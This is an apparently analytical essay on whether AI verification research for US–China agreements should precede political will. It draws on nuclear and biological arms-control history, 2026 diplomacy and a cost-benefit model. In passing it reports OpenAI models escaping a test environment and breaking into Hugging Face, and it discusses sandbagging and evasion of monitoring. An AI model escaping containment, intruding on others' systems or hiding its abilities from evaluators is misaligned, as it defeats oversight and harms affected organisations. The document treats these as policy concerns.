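Supporters of early research often appeal to nuclear arms control. Amodo writes that verification technologies "enabled extraordinary international coordination on nuclear development". If working instruments helped persuade governments to sign treaties, that is a reason to build the AI equivalents now. But if governments paid for the instruments only after deciding they wanted a treaty, the research could wait until governments want an AI agreement. The longest record to check this against is the effort to detect nuclear explosions, which began in earnest in 1958. Governments did not sign a complete test ban until 1996.

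### Nuclear tests from 1958 to 1963

By 1958 radioactive fallout had turned many people against nuclear testing, and the American and Soviet leaders, Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev, were exchanging letters about a ban. Eisenhower wanted scientists to work out the monitoring before politicians negotiated, and Khrushchev agreed. That summer, scientists from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva as the Conference of Experts. In about seven weeks they designed a worldwide network of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships. They expected it to detect explosions as small as 1 to 5 kilotons, well below the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors would visit the sites of tremors that nobody could identify from the instruments.

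Political interest came first here, since the conference grew out of the leaders' letters, but the scientists' report helped turn that interest into action. Formal negotiations opened at the end of October, and the three nuclear powers stopped testing soon afterwards.

Then further research made agreement harder, and technology became a real constraint on banning underground tests. The scientists had based their underground estimates largely on a single American explosion. New tests in Nevada that autumn gave weaker signals than they had predicted, which meant that many more small earthquakes would look like possible tests. Soviet officials saw the new data as an excuse to reopen a settled question. American physicists also worked out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, and opponents of a ban later exploited this problem.

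The United States responded with Project Vela, which the Pentagon's research agency began in 1959. One branch, Vela Uniform, studied underground explosions, and others developed ways to detect explosions at high altitude and in space. Vela Uniform had cost roughly $250 million by the early 1970s, an enormous sum for seismology, which had been a small academic field. The money paid for about 120 identical recording stations in some 60 countries, so seismologists could finally compare records from different places directly. They used the records to map where earthquakes happen and which way the rock slips. The results became some of the best evidence for plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's surface consists of slowly moving plates. Vela's satellites also happened to discover gamma-ray bursts, which are flashes of radiation from distant galaxies.

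None of these benefits required a treaty. American intelligence also had a lasting use for Vela's results, because it wanted to know about Soviet tests whether or not a ban existed. The closest AI equivalent to Vela is research on finding hidden data centres. The benefits to geology and astronomy are a weaker precedent, because nobody planned them and AI verification may not have similar ones.

Fear did more than Vela to bring about the 1963 treaty. Baker quotes a retired diplomat who called the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 the trigger for serious nuclear negotiations. Even then, the two sides could not agree whether to allow three or seven inspections a year. Khrushchev had gathered from conversations between officials that Washington would settle for three, and he felt misled when it didn't. Negotiators got around the deadlock by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. Daley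 points out that these were the tests that required intrusive verification.

Tests in the atmosphere were much easier to monitor because they released radioactive debris that aircraft could collect far from the test site. The United States had discovered the first Soviet bomb this way in 1949. Politics explains why there was a treaty in 1963, and the available technology helps explain why it left out underground tests. Better instruments would have left fewer underground tremors to investigate, but a government that wanted a complete ban badly enough could also have given way on four inspections. The omission of underground tests had lasting effects, since the United States carried out most of its more than 1,000 nuclear tests after 1963.

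### The long road to a complete ban

In 1976, before negotiations on a complete ban on nuclear tests had resumed, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to design an international exchange of seismic data. When American, British and Soviet officials began talks the following year, the Soviet Union accepted in principle both monitoring stations on its soil and voluntary inspections, which considerably narrowed the old dispute over access. But relations collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and by 1982, when Ronald Reagan decided not to resume the talks, politics was the main constraint.

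The scientists carried on regardless, running worldwide trials in 1984 and 1991 and beginning a third in 1995. In the first trial, countries mostly exchanged summary measurements, and in the second they exchanged full recordings. Daley credits the group with two decades of work on ideas that later went into the 1996 treaty, and takes this as evidence that joint technical testing can precede political agreement. He also calls it an imperfect model, because the group worked inside existing arms control institutions, which have no equivalent in AI.

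Another dispute concerned the size of explosions. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate did not approve it. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. Many seismologists disagreed. The rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs more of an explosion's signal than the rock beneath the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, so a formula based on Nevada tests made Soviet explosions look larger than they were.

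In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put American seismometers near the Kazakh site. Two years later the American and Soviet governments held the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each side measured one of the other's explosions, first in Nevada and then in Kazakhstan. To find out how powerful an explosion was, they lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb and timed how quickly the shock wave crushed it. They could then check their seismic estimates against that figure. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December, 16 years after it was signed.

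In this case, the research followed a change in political will and made it easier to act on. Technology was only a small part of the obstacle. Seismologists could already explain most of the discrepancy, and the experiment was possible because Mikhail Gorbachev was willing to admit foreigners. But the experiment gave an administration that had accused Moscow of cheating a respectable reason to change its position.

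The final negotiations went faster. They began in January 1994, after the Cold War had ended and both Russia and the United States had stopped testing, and the treaty was ready for signature in September 1996. By then, the scientists' third trial was already running as a prototype of the monitoring system. Political change made the treaty possible, and two decades of preparation probably saved the negotiators some time, though nobody can say how much.

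Politics has also kept the treaty from taking effect. Forty-four named countries have to ratify it first. Baker counted eight that had not, and Russia became the ninth when it withdrew its ratification in November 2023. The US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999. The monitoring system, with about 300 sensor stations, works anyway, and it detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017.

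### Research that didn't lead to a treaty

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, began the Trilateral Initiative. The two countries wanted to show that they were putting plutonium from old warheads permanently beyond military use. But the inspectors might come from countries without nuclear weapons, and the plutonium's shape and composition could reveal how the warheads worked.

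Their solution was an "information barrier". An instrument measured the radiation from a sealed container, and a simple computer compared the readings with agreed limits. Inspectors saw only lights, and a green light meant, for example, that the container held more than a minimum amount of weapons-grade plutonium. Cankaya's sealed room for AI, which lets out only a verdict, works on the same principle.

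By 2002 the partners had prototype equipment and a draft legal agreement. They declared the work complete, but neither country put its plutonium under the system. Technical problems remained, including how each side could trust the electronics, but the initiative ended because new leaders in both countries had other priorities. This is the strongest case here against the idea that good tools create political will, because no agreement followed despite official sponsors, six years of joint work and a solution to the central technical problem.

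Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007, to find out how a country without nuclear weapons could help to verify the dismantling of a warhead. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played a nuclear power, with radioactive cobalt standing in for plutonium, and British staff played the inspectors. The two countries also designed and built an information barrier, working jointly so that each understood every part of it. No treaty on dismantling warheads followed, but none was under negotiation either. The work shows that a nuclear power and a non-nuclear one can develop such equipment together without giving away weapon designs. It is weak evidence of whether rivals would do the same, because Britain and Norway are allies.

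Biological weapons are harder to classify. States banned them in 1972 without an inspection system, and the Soviet Union then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. After the Cold War, governments asked experts to assess possible checks. In 1993 the experts reported on 21 measures and found that some combinations could be useful. Negotiations on a verification protocol began in 1995 and ran until July 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would endanger commercial and biodefence secrets.

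The talks failed for both technical and political reasons. Daley notes that the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, so even an inspector standing next to it may not learn much. He also attributes the failure to ordinary political disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls. More research might have produced checks that revealed less confidential information, but it would not have settled the dispute over export controls, which some developing countries wanted to loosen.

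### Treaties that needed little research

Some agreements went ahead with hardly any cooperative verification. SALT I, the first agreement to limit American and Soviet long-range missiles, took effect in 1972 without inspectors. Each side watched the other with satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its missiles from them. The United States had been photographing Soviet missile sites from space since 1960 for its own intelligence, so it did not have to develop the satellites for arms control.

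Relying on satellites for verification helped keep SALT I narrow. The agreement limited silos and submarine launch tubes, which satellites could count. It did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, partly because satellites couldn't count them and partly because American officials wanted to keep their lead in multiple warheads. Both sides added thousands of warheads in the following years. A comparable AI agreement might limit the number of very large data centres but not what their chips do.

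Inspections came later and built on experience. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union first accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles, then extended them to long-range ones, where more was at stake. In his account, the strongest system of each type has had no known major failure, but some earlier, weaker systems missed serious violations.

The quickest improvement on record followed one of those failures, in Iraq. The IAEA had inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites for years, but after the 1991 Gulf War the world learned that Iraq had come close to building a bomb at undeclared sites. Member states then wanted a stronger system. The agency tested new methods, including wiping surfaces for traces of nuclear material, and by 1997 it had a model agreement that gave inspectors much wider access. Political will came first in this case, and the necessary research took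 only a few years. But the agency already had inspectors, laboratories and legal authority to build on, so even this case gives limited support to delaying research until there is political will.

### Who decides what is adequate?

In several of these cases, governments drew opposite conclusions from the same instruments. Nancy Gallagher's history, as Daley summarises it, explains why. Researchers can narrow the range of reasonable opinions by working out what instruments can detect, what resources evasion takes, and how often false alarms occur. But science can't settle which of the remaining risks are acceptable, so whether verification is "adequate" is a political judgement.

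The American standard for verification has changed with the government. Richard Nixon's officials considered SALT I adequately verifiable if they could detect significant cheating in time to respond. Reagan's officials thought that too lenient and demanded "effective" verification. But in 1988 Reagan's adviser Paul Nitze defined "effective" as able to detect a militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side any benefit from it. That definition was close to the one Nixon's officials had used, and it had changed far less than relations with Moscow had.

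Better monitoring does not necessarily change political decisions, as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows. In 1999, opponents in the US Senate argued that a country could hide very small explosions, and supporters replied that such explosions would have little military use. In 2012, a panel of the US National Academies found that monitoring had improved substantially, but the Senate did not vote on the treaty again.

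Any limit on AI training would require the same kind of judgement. According to Daley, negotiators would have to decide, among other things, how large an undeclared training run the system must catch, how quickly and with what probability, how to add up a run that a company has split among several sites, and when better algorithms had made the limit obsolete. In an example Gan modelled, a 32 per cent chance of timely detection was enough to deter cheating, but a senator would probably find it hard to defend a treaty on that basis.

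### What a handful of cases can show

The cases don't follow a single order.

| Case | What came first | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Political interest, then research | Underground tests: technology and politics |
| SALT I, 1972 | Satellites built for spying | Politics, once satellites could count launchers |
| 150-kiloton limit, 1974 to 1990 | The treaty, then a joint experiment | Mostly politics |
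| Stronger IAEA inspections, 1991 to 1997 | Political will after a failure | Legal authority and methods |
| Complete test ban, 1996 | Research from 1976 | Politics, which still keeps it from taking effect |
| Trilateral Initiative, 1996 to 2002 | Official interest, then prototypes | Politics |
| Biological weapons protocol, 1995 to 2001 | A ban, then studies of how to check it | Technology and politics |

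The Trilateral Initiative shows that solving the technical problem does not guarantee a treaty. SALT I shows that two rivals can sometimes do without elaborate joint checks. These conclusions are modest, so one clear example is enough to support each.

It is much harder to show that research ever caused an agreement. Almost any programme that began in 1959 would have come before a treaty signed in 1996, even if it had made no difference. Governments also tend to fund verification research when they already expect to negotiate, as they did in 1958, so research and treaties would appear together because both came from the same political interest. Separating the effect of research from that of political interest would require cases in which governments were equally keen on an agreement but had very different verification tools, and there have been few.

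The cases are also few and closely connected. Baker counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements since the Second World War, but only two other major arms agreements that had them. Most of the important ones involved the same two superpowers, and each treaty borrowed from earlier ones, so they amount to fewer than a dozen independent tests. Historians also write more about famous treaties than about forgotten prototypes, so if many research projects led nowhere, a list of well-known cases makes research look more productive than it was.

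The record best supports a weaker version of Amodo's claim. Once governments wanted an agreement, verification technology often affected what it could cover, and sometimes how quickly they could conclude it. There is little sign that the technology made them want one. The joint seismic work may be a partial exception, because it brought scientists from both blocs together for years and some of them advised their governments, but it is hard to establish whether that changed any leader's mind.

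The value of AI verification research therefore depends heavily on how likely governments are to come to want an agreement for reasons other than the research.

### Political will at the end of 2026

Several political initiatives in the second half of 2026 dealt with AI risk. None commits any government or company to verification, though some come closer than others.

The statement that asks most directly for tools is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which AI company employees asked Washington to support an international effort to build the means of slowing down. Its website lists 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. But the statement doesn't use the word "verification", and it doesn't oblige any of their companies to admit an inspector or fund a prototype.

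John Schulman, a signatory and the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, went further than the statement in a personal comment. He wrote that he would like laboratories to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Nolan, who reported on the statement for Fortune, called its language careful and slightly vague. Vague wording makes it easier for rivals to sign the same statement, but it also leaves unclear how many of them would still agree if the tools existed.

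The US and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The dialogue is meant for exchanging views on risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and neither quoted passage mentions limits on AI or any way to check them.

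The incident channel is also still mostly an intention. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that two months after the announcement, no public document explained who would staff the channel, which incidents a government should report or what would happen after a warning. Even a working channel would carry only what each side chose to say. If China reported that one of its models had escaped, American officials would have no independent way to confirm it, nor could they tell from a lack of reports whether an incident had occurred.

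The next round of the dialogue was due in November, but by the 17th the governments had not announced a date. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent counted their understanding on keeping humans in charge of military AI among the trip's main achievements. The report mentions no result from the dialogue itself. The understanding would be exceptionally hard to verify, because a human who approves every recommendation within seconds would look much the same from outside as one who exercises real judgement.

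Britain's proposal is broader but less advanced, with no agreement yet to sign. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which the UK Prime Minister's Office published on 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants to use the role to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The independent checks could develop into verification, depending on who carries them out and whether a government can refuse them.

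The most detailed work on verification comes from people without the power to commit anyone to an agreement. On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Shih and colleagues published a paper on how the United States and China could check AI commitments. They want to turn general goals into concrete, checkable claims, and they discuss three approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They say some of the mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing, as well as work with governments and industry.

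### Is this the start of something?

Optimists can point to how quickly the subject has moved up the agenda. The two presidents have discussed AI at two summits in three months. Bessent said he expected the November talks to cover checks on advanced systems before their release, which would at least raise the question of evidence. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, argued that the two countries could use their September meeting to start giving researchers the time they need to keep AI under control. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at a Chinese university, sees signs that both countries are starting to agree that AI safety is important, and cites laboratory leaders on both sides.

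In a more cautious version of this view, cooperation would begin small. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in EconoTimes, suggests limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends "AI safety in parallel", which he describes as modest and pragmatic. The name suggests that each country would do much of the work at home. That would require little verification at first, but it could give engineers in both countries the similar standards and methods that a later verification system would need.

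The sceptical reading starts with the American government's statements. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at Shenzhen Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety. Two months earlier in Washington, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), Xi had urged safeguards and Trump had resisted curbs. After Shenzhen, Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips it rents abroad. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new restrictions to test a fragile détente.

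Xi's words are not strong evidence of political will either. China is behind in advanced chips, so it has an obvious interest in slowing the leader down. An offer to let foreigners check a Chinese data centre would be stronger evidence. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that rivalry over hardware, commerce and military uses leaves any bilateral talks on AI safety vulnerable to disputes over intent, access and verification.

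The sceptics describe the present more accurately. Both governments are willing to talk, and some influential people in the industry want the option of slowing down, but neither government has publicly offered to accept limits on its frontier AI or checks on its data centres. They have not yet reached the stage that the nuclear powers reached in 1958, when two leaders who were considering a specific ban sent official experts to work out how to monitor it. The incident channel looks more like the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, which needed no verification. The partial test ban followed the hotline agreement in less than two months, but so did another quarter of a century of arms racing, so the hotline is a poor guide to what will follow the incident channel.

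The paper by Shih and colleagues has a more encouraging parallel in a 1986 project, in which American scientists took seismometers to Kazakhstan while the American and Soviet governments were still arguing about cheating. Like the paper, that project began outside government, but it needed Moscow's permission and produced measurements that both sides could use. A joint test on a real server, with Chinese and American engineers each trying to fool the other's equipment, would be a much clearer sign of progress than another statement of principle.

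Political will can also change faster than the current diplomacy suggests. Governments signed the partial test ban less than ten months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A much worse incident could make both governments want an agreement within months. They would then have to base it on whatever checks already worked, as the negotiators did in 1963.

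## Is it worth starting before anyone knows which race this is?

A crisis could make Washington and Beijing want an agreement, but perhaps only for a few months. Most verification tools would take years to build. A funder therefore has to decide whether to pay for them before knowing what kind of race this is or whether either government will ever ask for them.

### How long would the tools take?

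In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identified the tools that need a lot of work before anyone can rely on them. Its estimates are rough and assume that a state with ample resources will try to defeat the tools.

| Tool | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips | None |
| Sensors that recognise approved jobs from labelled examples | Under 2 years, plus time to make the equipment |
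| Secure processors added to existing chips | 1 to 3 years |
| New chips with stronger security | 2 to 5 years, including time to spread through the world's stock |
| Chips that can run models but not train them | At least 2 years, plus mass production |
| A data centre that both sides trust | Possibly years of joint work |
| Protection of model weights against the most capable states | Possibly many years |

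Harack and colleagues' estimate of a few years for checks on data centres also depends on "serious efforts". Both estimates count from when that work starts. Two years after the first estimates appeared, Amodo's pilot still covers a single rack.

New chips could spread quickly once they existed, because data centres buy so many. If the world's computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, chips sold after the new design's release would provide three-quarters of the total within a year and 94 per cent within two. But a government planning a breakout could still use older chips.

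Some delays can't be made up later. If companies sell chips without recording where they go, inspectors may never find them all. Similarly, inspectors can monitor every use of a model while its weights are kept in a few guarded data centres, but not once someone has stolen a copy. Tracking chips and guarding weights are mostly jobs for governments and companies, though, not for researchers funded by grants.

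### Who is paying for the work now?

Hardly anyone is working on how to verify international AI agreements. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, tomsmilton estimated in August 2026 that the world had spent less than £15 million on technical research in this area, and possibly as little as £5 million. About 15 engineers worked on it full time. Fewer than a dozen projects existed, and fewer than three of them had more than five full-time staff.

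The writer of these estimates runs Amodo and was asking the British government to start a programme, so would gain if the field looked neglected. But Fist and colleagues found barely 50 people in the field, even counting non-engineers. The prototype cluster they want might cost tens of millions of dollars, which could be more than the whole field has spent so far.

The proposed British programme would start at about £10 million. It would set up a verification team in the UK's AI Security Institute, give early grants to outside groups, and run joint experiments with companies and other governments. Britain has done similar work before, holding mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites around 1988 to 1990 to find out whether it could prove compliance without giving away secrets. A government could do the same in its own data centres without waiting for a foreign partner.

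tomsmilton blames the shortage of projects partly on a bystander effect. AI companies describe these tools in blog posts and their employees sign letters asking for them, but each potential funder can hope that another will pay.

### Why late money buys less

In a crisis, governments could spend far more than £10 million, but some of the work would still have to happen in order. Engineers have to build a device before the red team can attack it, and the red team has to find a flaw before engineers can repair it.

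Suppose a tool takes 12 months to design and build, then three rounds of attack and repair at four months each, then 12 months for engineers from both countries to examine and install it, for a total of 36 months. Spending ten times as much might cut the first stage to four months by letting a government run several designs at once. If the other stages took as long as before, the total would still be 28 months. AI may speed up the design and some of the testing, but Chinese officials would still want their own people to take the American equipment apart.

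A data centre that both sides trust would be especially hard to set up quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that both sides would need to be confident that none of the many companies in the supply chain had put a weakness in the chips. Nobody yet knows what evidence would be enough to give them that confidence.

The number of engineers is another constraint. If the field doubled every year, it would grow from 15 engineers to 120 in three years. A government in a hurry could hire experienced engineers from chip companies, but those engineers would have to learn to treat the building's owner as the attacker.

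If a political opening is short, these delays can determine whether the tool is ready before it closes. Suppose openings last 18 months on average and are equally likely to close in any month. If work on the 36-month tool starts when the opening does, there is about a 14 per cent chance that the opening lasts until the tool is finished. The tenfold budget raises that chance to 21 per cent. With the normal budget and a two-year head start, it is 51 per cent.

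If verification research is finished too late for a political opening, negotiators may still reach a narrower treaty. The 1963 nuclear test ban left out the tests that negotiators couldn't agree how to check. The loss from late research might therefore be the difference in value between a broad agreement and a narrow one, which could be much less than the value of the broad one.

### Will the limit still mean anything?

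A tool that arrives in time may still enforce the wrong limit, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations now would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. The caps in the treaty drafts differ by a factor of 1,000, and the compute needed would fall by that much in less than four years.

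This does the most damage to efforts to find hidden sites. A site needs about 10,000 H100s to draw enough power for satellites to find it reliably. A training run that needs that many today would need about 1,700 after one year and 280 after two, which would fit in three containers holding 100 chips each.

The decline may be slower for a small secret project. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large training runs more than small ones. In an invented example, the same method makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. If a hidden project's efficiency tripled each year, the 10,000 chips would fall to about 1,100 after two years, still well below what satellites reliably find.

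Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used under 10^26 operations suggests that some caps are already too loose. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a 10^26 threshold on its own could miss capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for domestic regulation of large developers. At a sixfold yearly gain, that tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of progress.

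*AI Preparedness*, a report from the European think tank CFG, recommends the opposite for the EU, which already uses 10^25: raising the threshold as frontier models use more compute. The two proposals serve different purposes. A threshold meant to catch a fixed level of danger has to fall as methods improve, while one meant to catch only the largest developers has to rise as they spend more. A treaty would soon produce disputes if it didn't specify which purpose its threshold served.

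Readers of backslashN's post disagreed about how badly the disclosure damages compute-based treaties. One replied that it depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, so the strongest could have used more than 10^26 operations. Another thought the disclosure showed that secret projects are easier than Plan A's designers assumed, so the plan's pause couldn't last as long. Both could be right, since a cap can cover today's most dangerous training runs but fail to cover equally dangerous runs two years later.

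Definitions in laws can go out of date too. Winter and Bullock describe a Californian bill, passed in 2024 and then vetoed, that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. By January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a leading reasoning model, R1, built on a model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock recommend letting a regulator update such definitions. A treaty could give a technical body the same power, although each state would worry about a rival's influence over it.

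### Limiting what models can do

Reasoning models gain abilities not only from training but also from the extra compute they use to work through a problem before they answer, which a cap on training doesn't count. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored lower on Anthropic's index of general capability, 137 to 149. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. The tests were run under different conditions, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

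Some developers would therefore rather limit the models themselves. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want laboratories to agree on how far AI may advance before they have to show new safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes basing these limits partly on pretraining loss. He has published OpenAI's own figures, although he says they show competitors more clearly where the company stands (quoted in thezvi, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

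Limits on loss can go out of date too. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A limit set 0.1 below the current level would have lasted about four and a half years at the old rate, but would last less than eight months at the new one.

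Developers could also get round such a limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, joke that someone could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it would look weak on this measure. They think the limit would help but rank it below other ways of slowing development. Radar Digital reports that Kaplan fears a limit on pretraining alone would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. Anthropic would test finished models and also measure how well they can evade monitoring and how much of the work on new systems they do. Independent evaluators would have access to the laboratories' internal processes.

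To check a limit on capability, a verifier has to confirm that the tested model is the one in use, that the test didn't leak to the developer, and that the model wasn't hiding its abilities. Harack and colleagues list the last problem, known as sandbagging, among the open challenges in testing models. They recommend equipment that both sides can inspect, with test questions that stay secret.

### Which tools survive a change of limit?

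Tools that check particular facts about a computation should last longer than tools designed for one threshold. The table covers two changes: a cap that falls sixfold in a year and a switch from compute to capability.

| Tool | If the cap falls sixfold | If the treaty limits capability |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Miss more of the sites that matter | Find large sites where untested models could run |
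| Chip counts and location reports | Have to cover smaller groups of chips | Help find untested models |
| Power sensors | Have to pick out smaller jobs | Reveal little about ability |
| Re-running samples | Needs about six times as many checks | Helps confirm that the tested model is the one in use |
| Sealed room | Does the same job | Can also host the tests |
| Chips with a fixed cap built in | Enforce an outdated rule | Enforce the wrong rule |

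Recomputation still works well under such gains because its accuracy depends on the number of checks, and each check takes little computing. Sixfold gains each year for two years would require 36 times as many checks. In Cankaya's example, auditing a large service took about one hundred-thousandth of its computing, so 36 times that would be about 0.04%. A sealed room could also measure a model's pretraining loss on secret text without showing the model to the verifier or the text to the developer.

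Chips that can run models but not train them are a riskier investment. They would take at least two years to develop, and AI developers might find ways to train models on them anyway. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that making such chips secure against a capable state could be impossible. The chips could still be useful for domestic rules, because companies are usually less able than states to get around a limit and more likely to have whistleblowers.

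None of the tools solves the problem of undeclared models. Every capability test needs a model to test, so finding hidden chips is useful under either kind of limit. Finding them gets harder each year as hidden projects need fewer chips.

### A small model of the decision

The considerations so far can be combined into one formula for the value of starting early. For each of the three kinds of race, the value of the research is the chance that an agreement becomes possible, times the chance that early research determines whether it happens, times the benefit of the agreement, plus the value of the by-products, minus the expected harm. The overall value is the sum of these three results, each weighted by the probability of that kind of race, minus the cost of the research.

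The figures below are invented to show how the formula works, with the programme costing $100 million and an agreement worth $20 billion. By-products include only what companies wouldn't have built anyway. The winner-take-all column stands for a race in which the leader has little reason to sign.

| | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Winner-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of this race | 40% | 40% | 20% |
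| Chance that an agreement becomes possible | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| Chance that early research decides it | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Expected benefit | $200m | $200m | $20m |
| By-products | $40m | $40m | $40m |
| Expected harm | $10m | $60m | $200m |
| Value before cost | $230m | $180m | −$140m |

In the trust dilemma, an agreement is easier to reach, but crude checks may be enough, so early research decides the outcome less often than in the prisoner's dilemma. The harm is largest in the winner-take-all race because a leaked secret or a mistaken belief that a rival is holding back could decide who wins. The weighted total is $136 million, or $36 million after subtracting the cost.

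On these figures, early research has a 0.82 per cent chance of producing an agreement that would not otherwise exist. It needs a 0.64 per cent chance to break even, which is the $100 million cost plus $68 million of expected harm, minus $40 million of by-products, divided by $20 billion. The estimate is close enough to break-even that a sceptic who thought an agreement half as likely would reject the programme.

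An agreement that prevented a catastrophe would be worth far more than $20 billion, but a leak or a false sense of security would do more harm when the stakes were higher. With stakes that high, the cost of the research would hardly matter, and the answer would depend on whether the research was more likely to help or to harm.

### Varying the assumptions

Robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, suits problems like this, where nobody can defend a single set of probabilities. An analyst runs a model with thousands of combinations of inputs, looks for the conditions that make a policy fail, and changes the policy to handle them.

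The next table is a miniature version, showing the net value of the $100 million programme for different stakes and chances of a winner-take-all race. It splits the remaining probability equally between the other two races and scales the harm with the stakes.

| Chance of a winner-take-all race | Stakes of $2bn | Stakes of $20bn | Stakes of $200bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$47m | $71m | $1,245m |
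| 20% | −$50m | $36m | $900m |
| 40% | −$57m | −$33m | $210m |
| 60% | −$64m | −$102m | −$480m |

The programme isn't worth its cost if the stakes are low. If a winner-take-all race is likely, it does more harm than good, and higher stakes make the result worse. At $20 billion, the programme stops being worthwhile once the chance of such a race exceeds about 30 per cent.

Making the programme cheaper would help with the first failure, and making it safer would help with the second. If researchers could halve the harm in a winner-take-all race, two of the negative cells would become positive. The value would rise from −$33 million to $7 million with a 40 per cent chance of such a race and stakes of $20 billion, and from −$480 million to $120 million with a 60 per cent chance and stakes of $200 billion. Spending to reduce leakage could therefore matter more than spending on more precise checks.

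A fuller study would also vary the lead time, how long the political opening lasts, how fast algorithms improve and how well intelligence agencies can find hidden sites. Some of these inputs are probably correlated. For example, rapid progress that frightened governments into talks could also make their compute cap obsolete.

CFG ran a simpler test by asking experts to score more than 40 policies for Europe across five possible futures. Verification was among the final 20. The report calls it essential if there is a US–China arms race or if an AI incident leads to diplomacy, important if AI automates its own development, moderately useful if a few companies dominate, and less urgent if progress slows.

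These ratings only weakly support the idea of a hedge, because they are expert judgements and depend partly on a European advantage. CFG hopes that Europe could act as a neutral verifier between two powers that distrust each other. CFG's futures also describe how AI might develop, which doesn't settle what each government wants. The arms race in those futures could be a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma, and verification would serve a different purpose in each.

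### Fund everything, wait, or buy the general parts?

A funder could also pay only for the parts with uses outside a treaty, such as recomputation and tamper evidence. Suppose these parts cost $40 million, produce by-products worth $35 million and cause half the full programme's harm. Suppose also that they provide 40 per cent of the full programme's benefit to a treaty, because negotiators would still have to build the joint facilities. The value of waiting is set at zero. The table shows the regret from each choice, in millions of dollars.

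| Kind of race | Fund everything now | Fund general parts now | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust dilemma | 0 | 60 | 130 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 35 | 80 |
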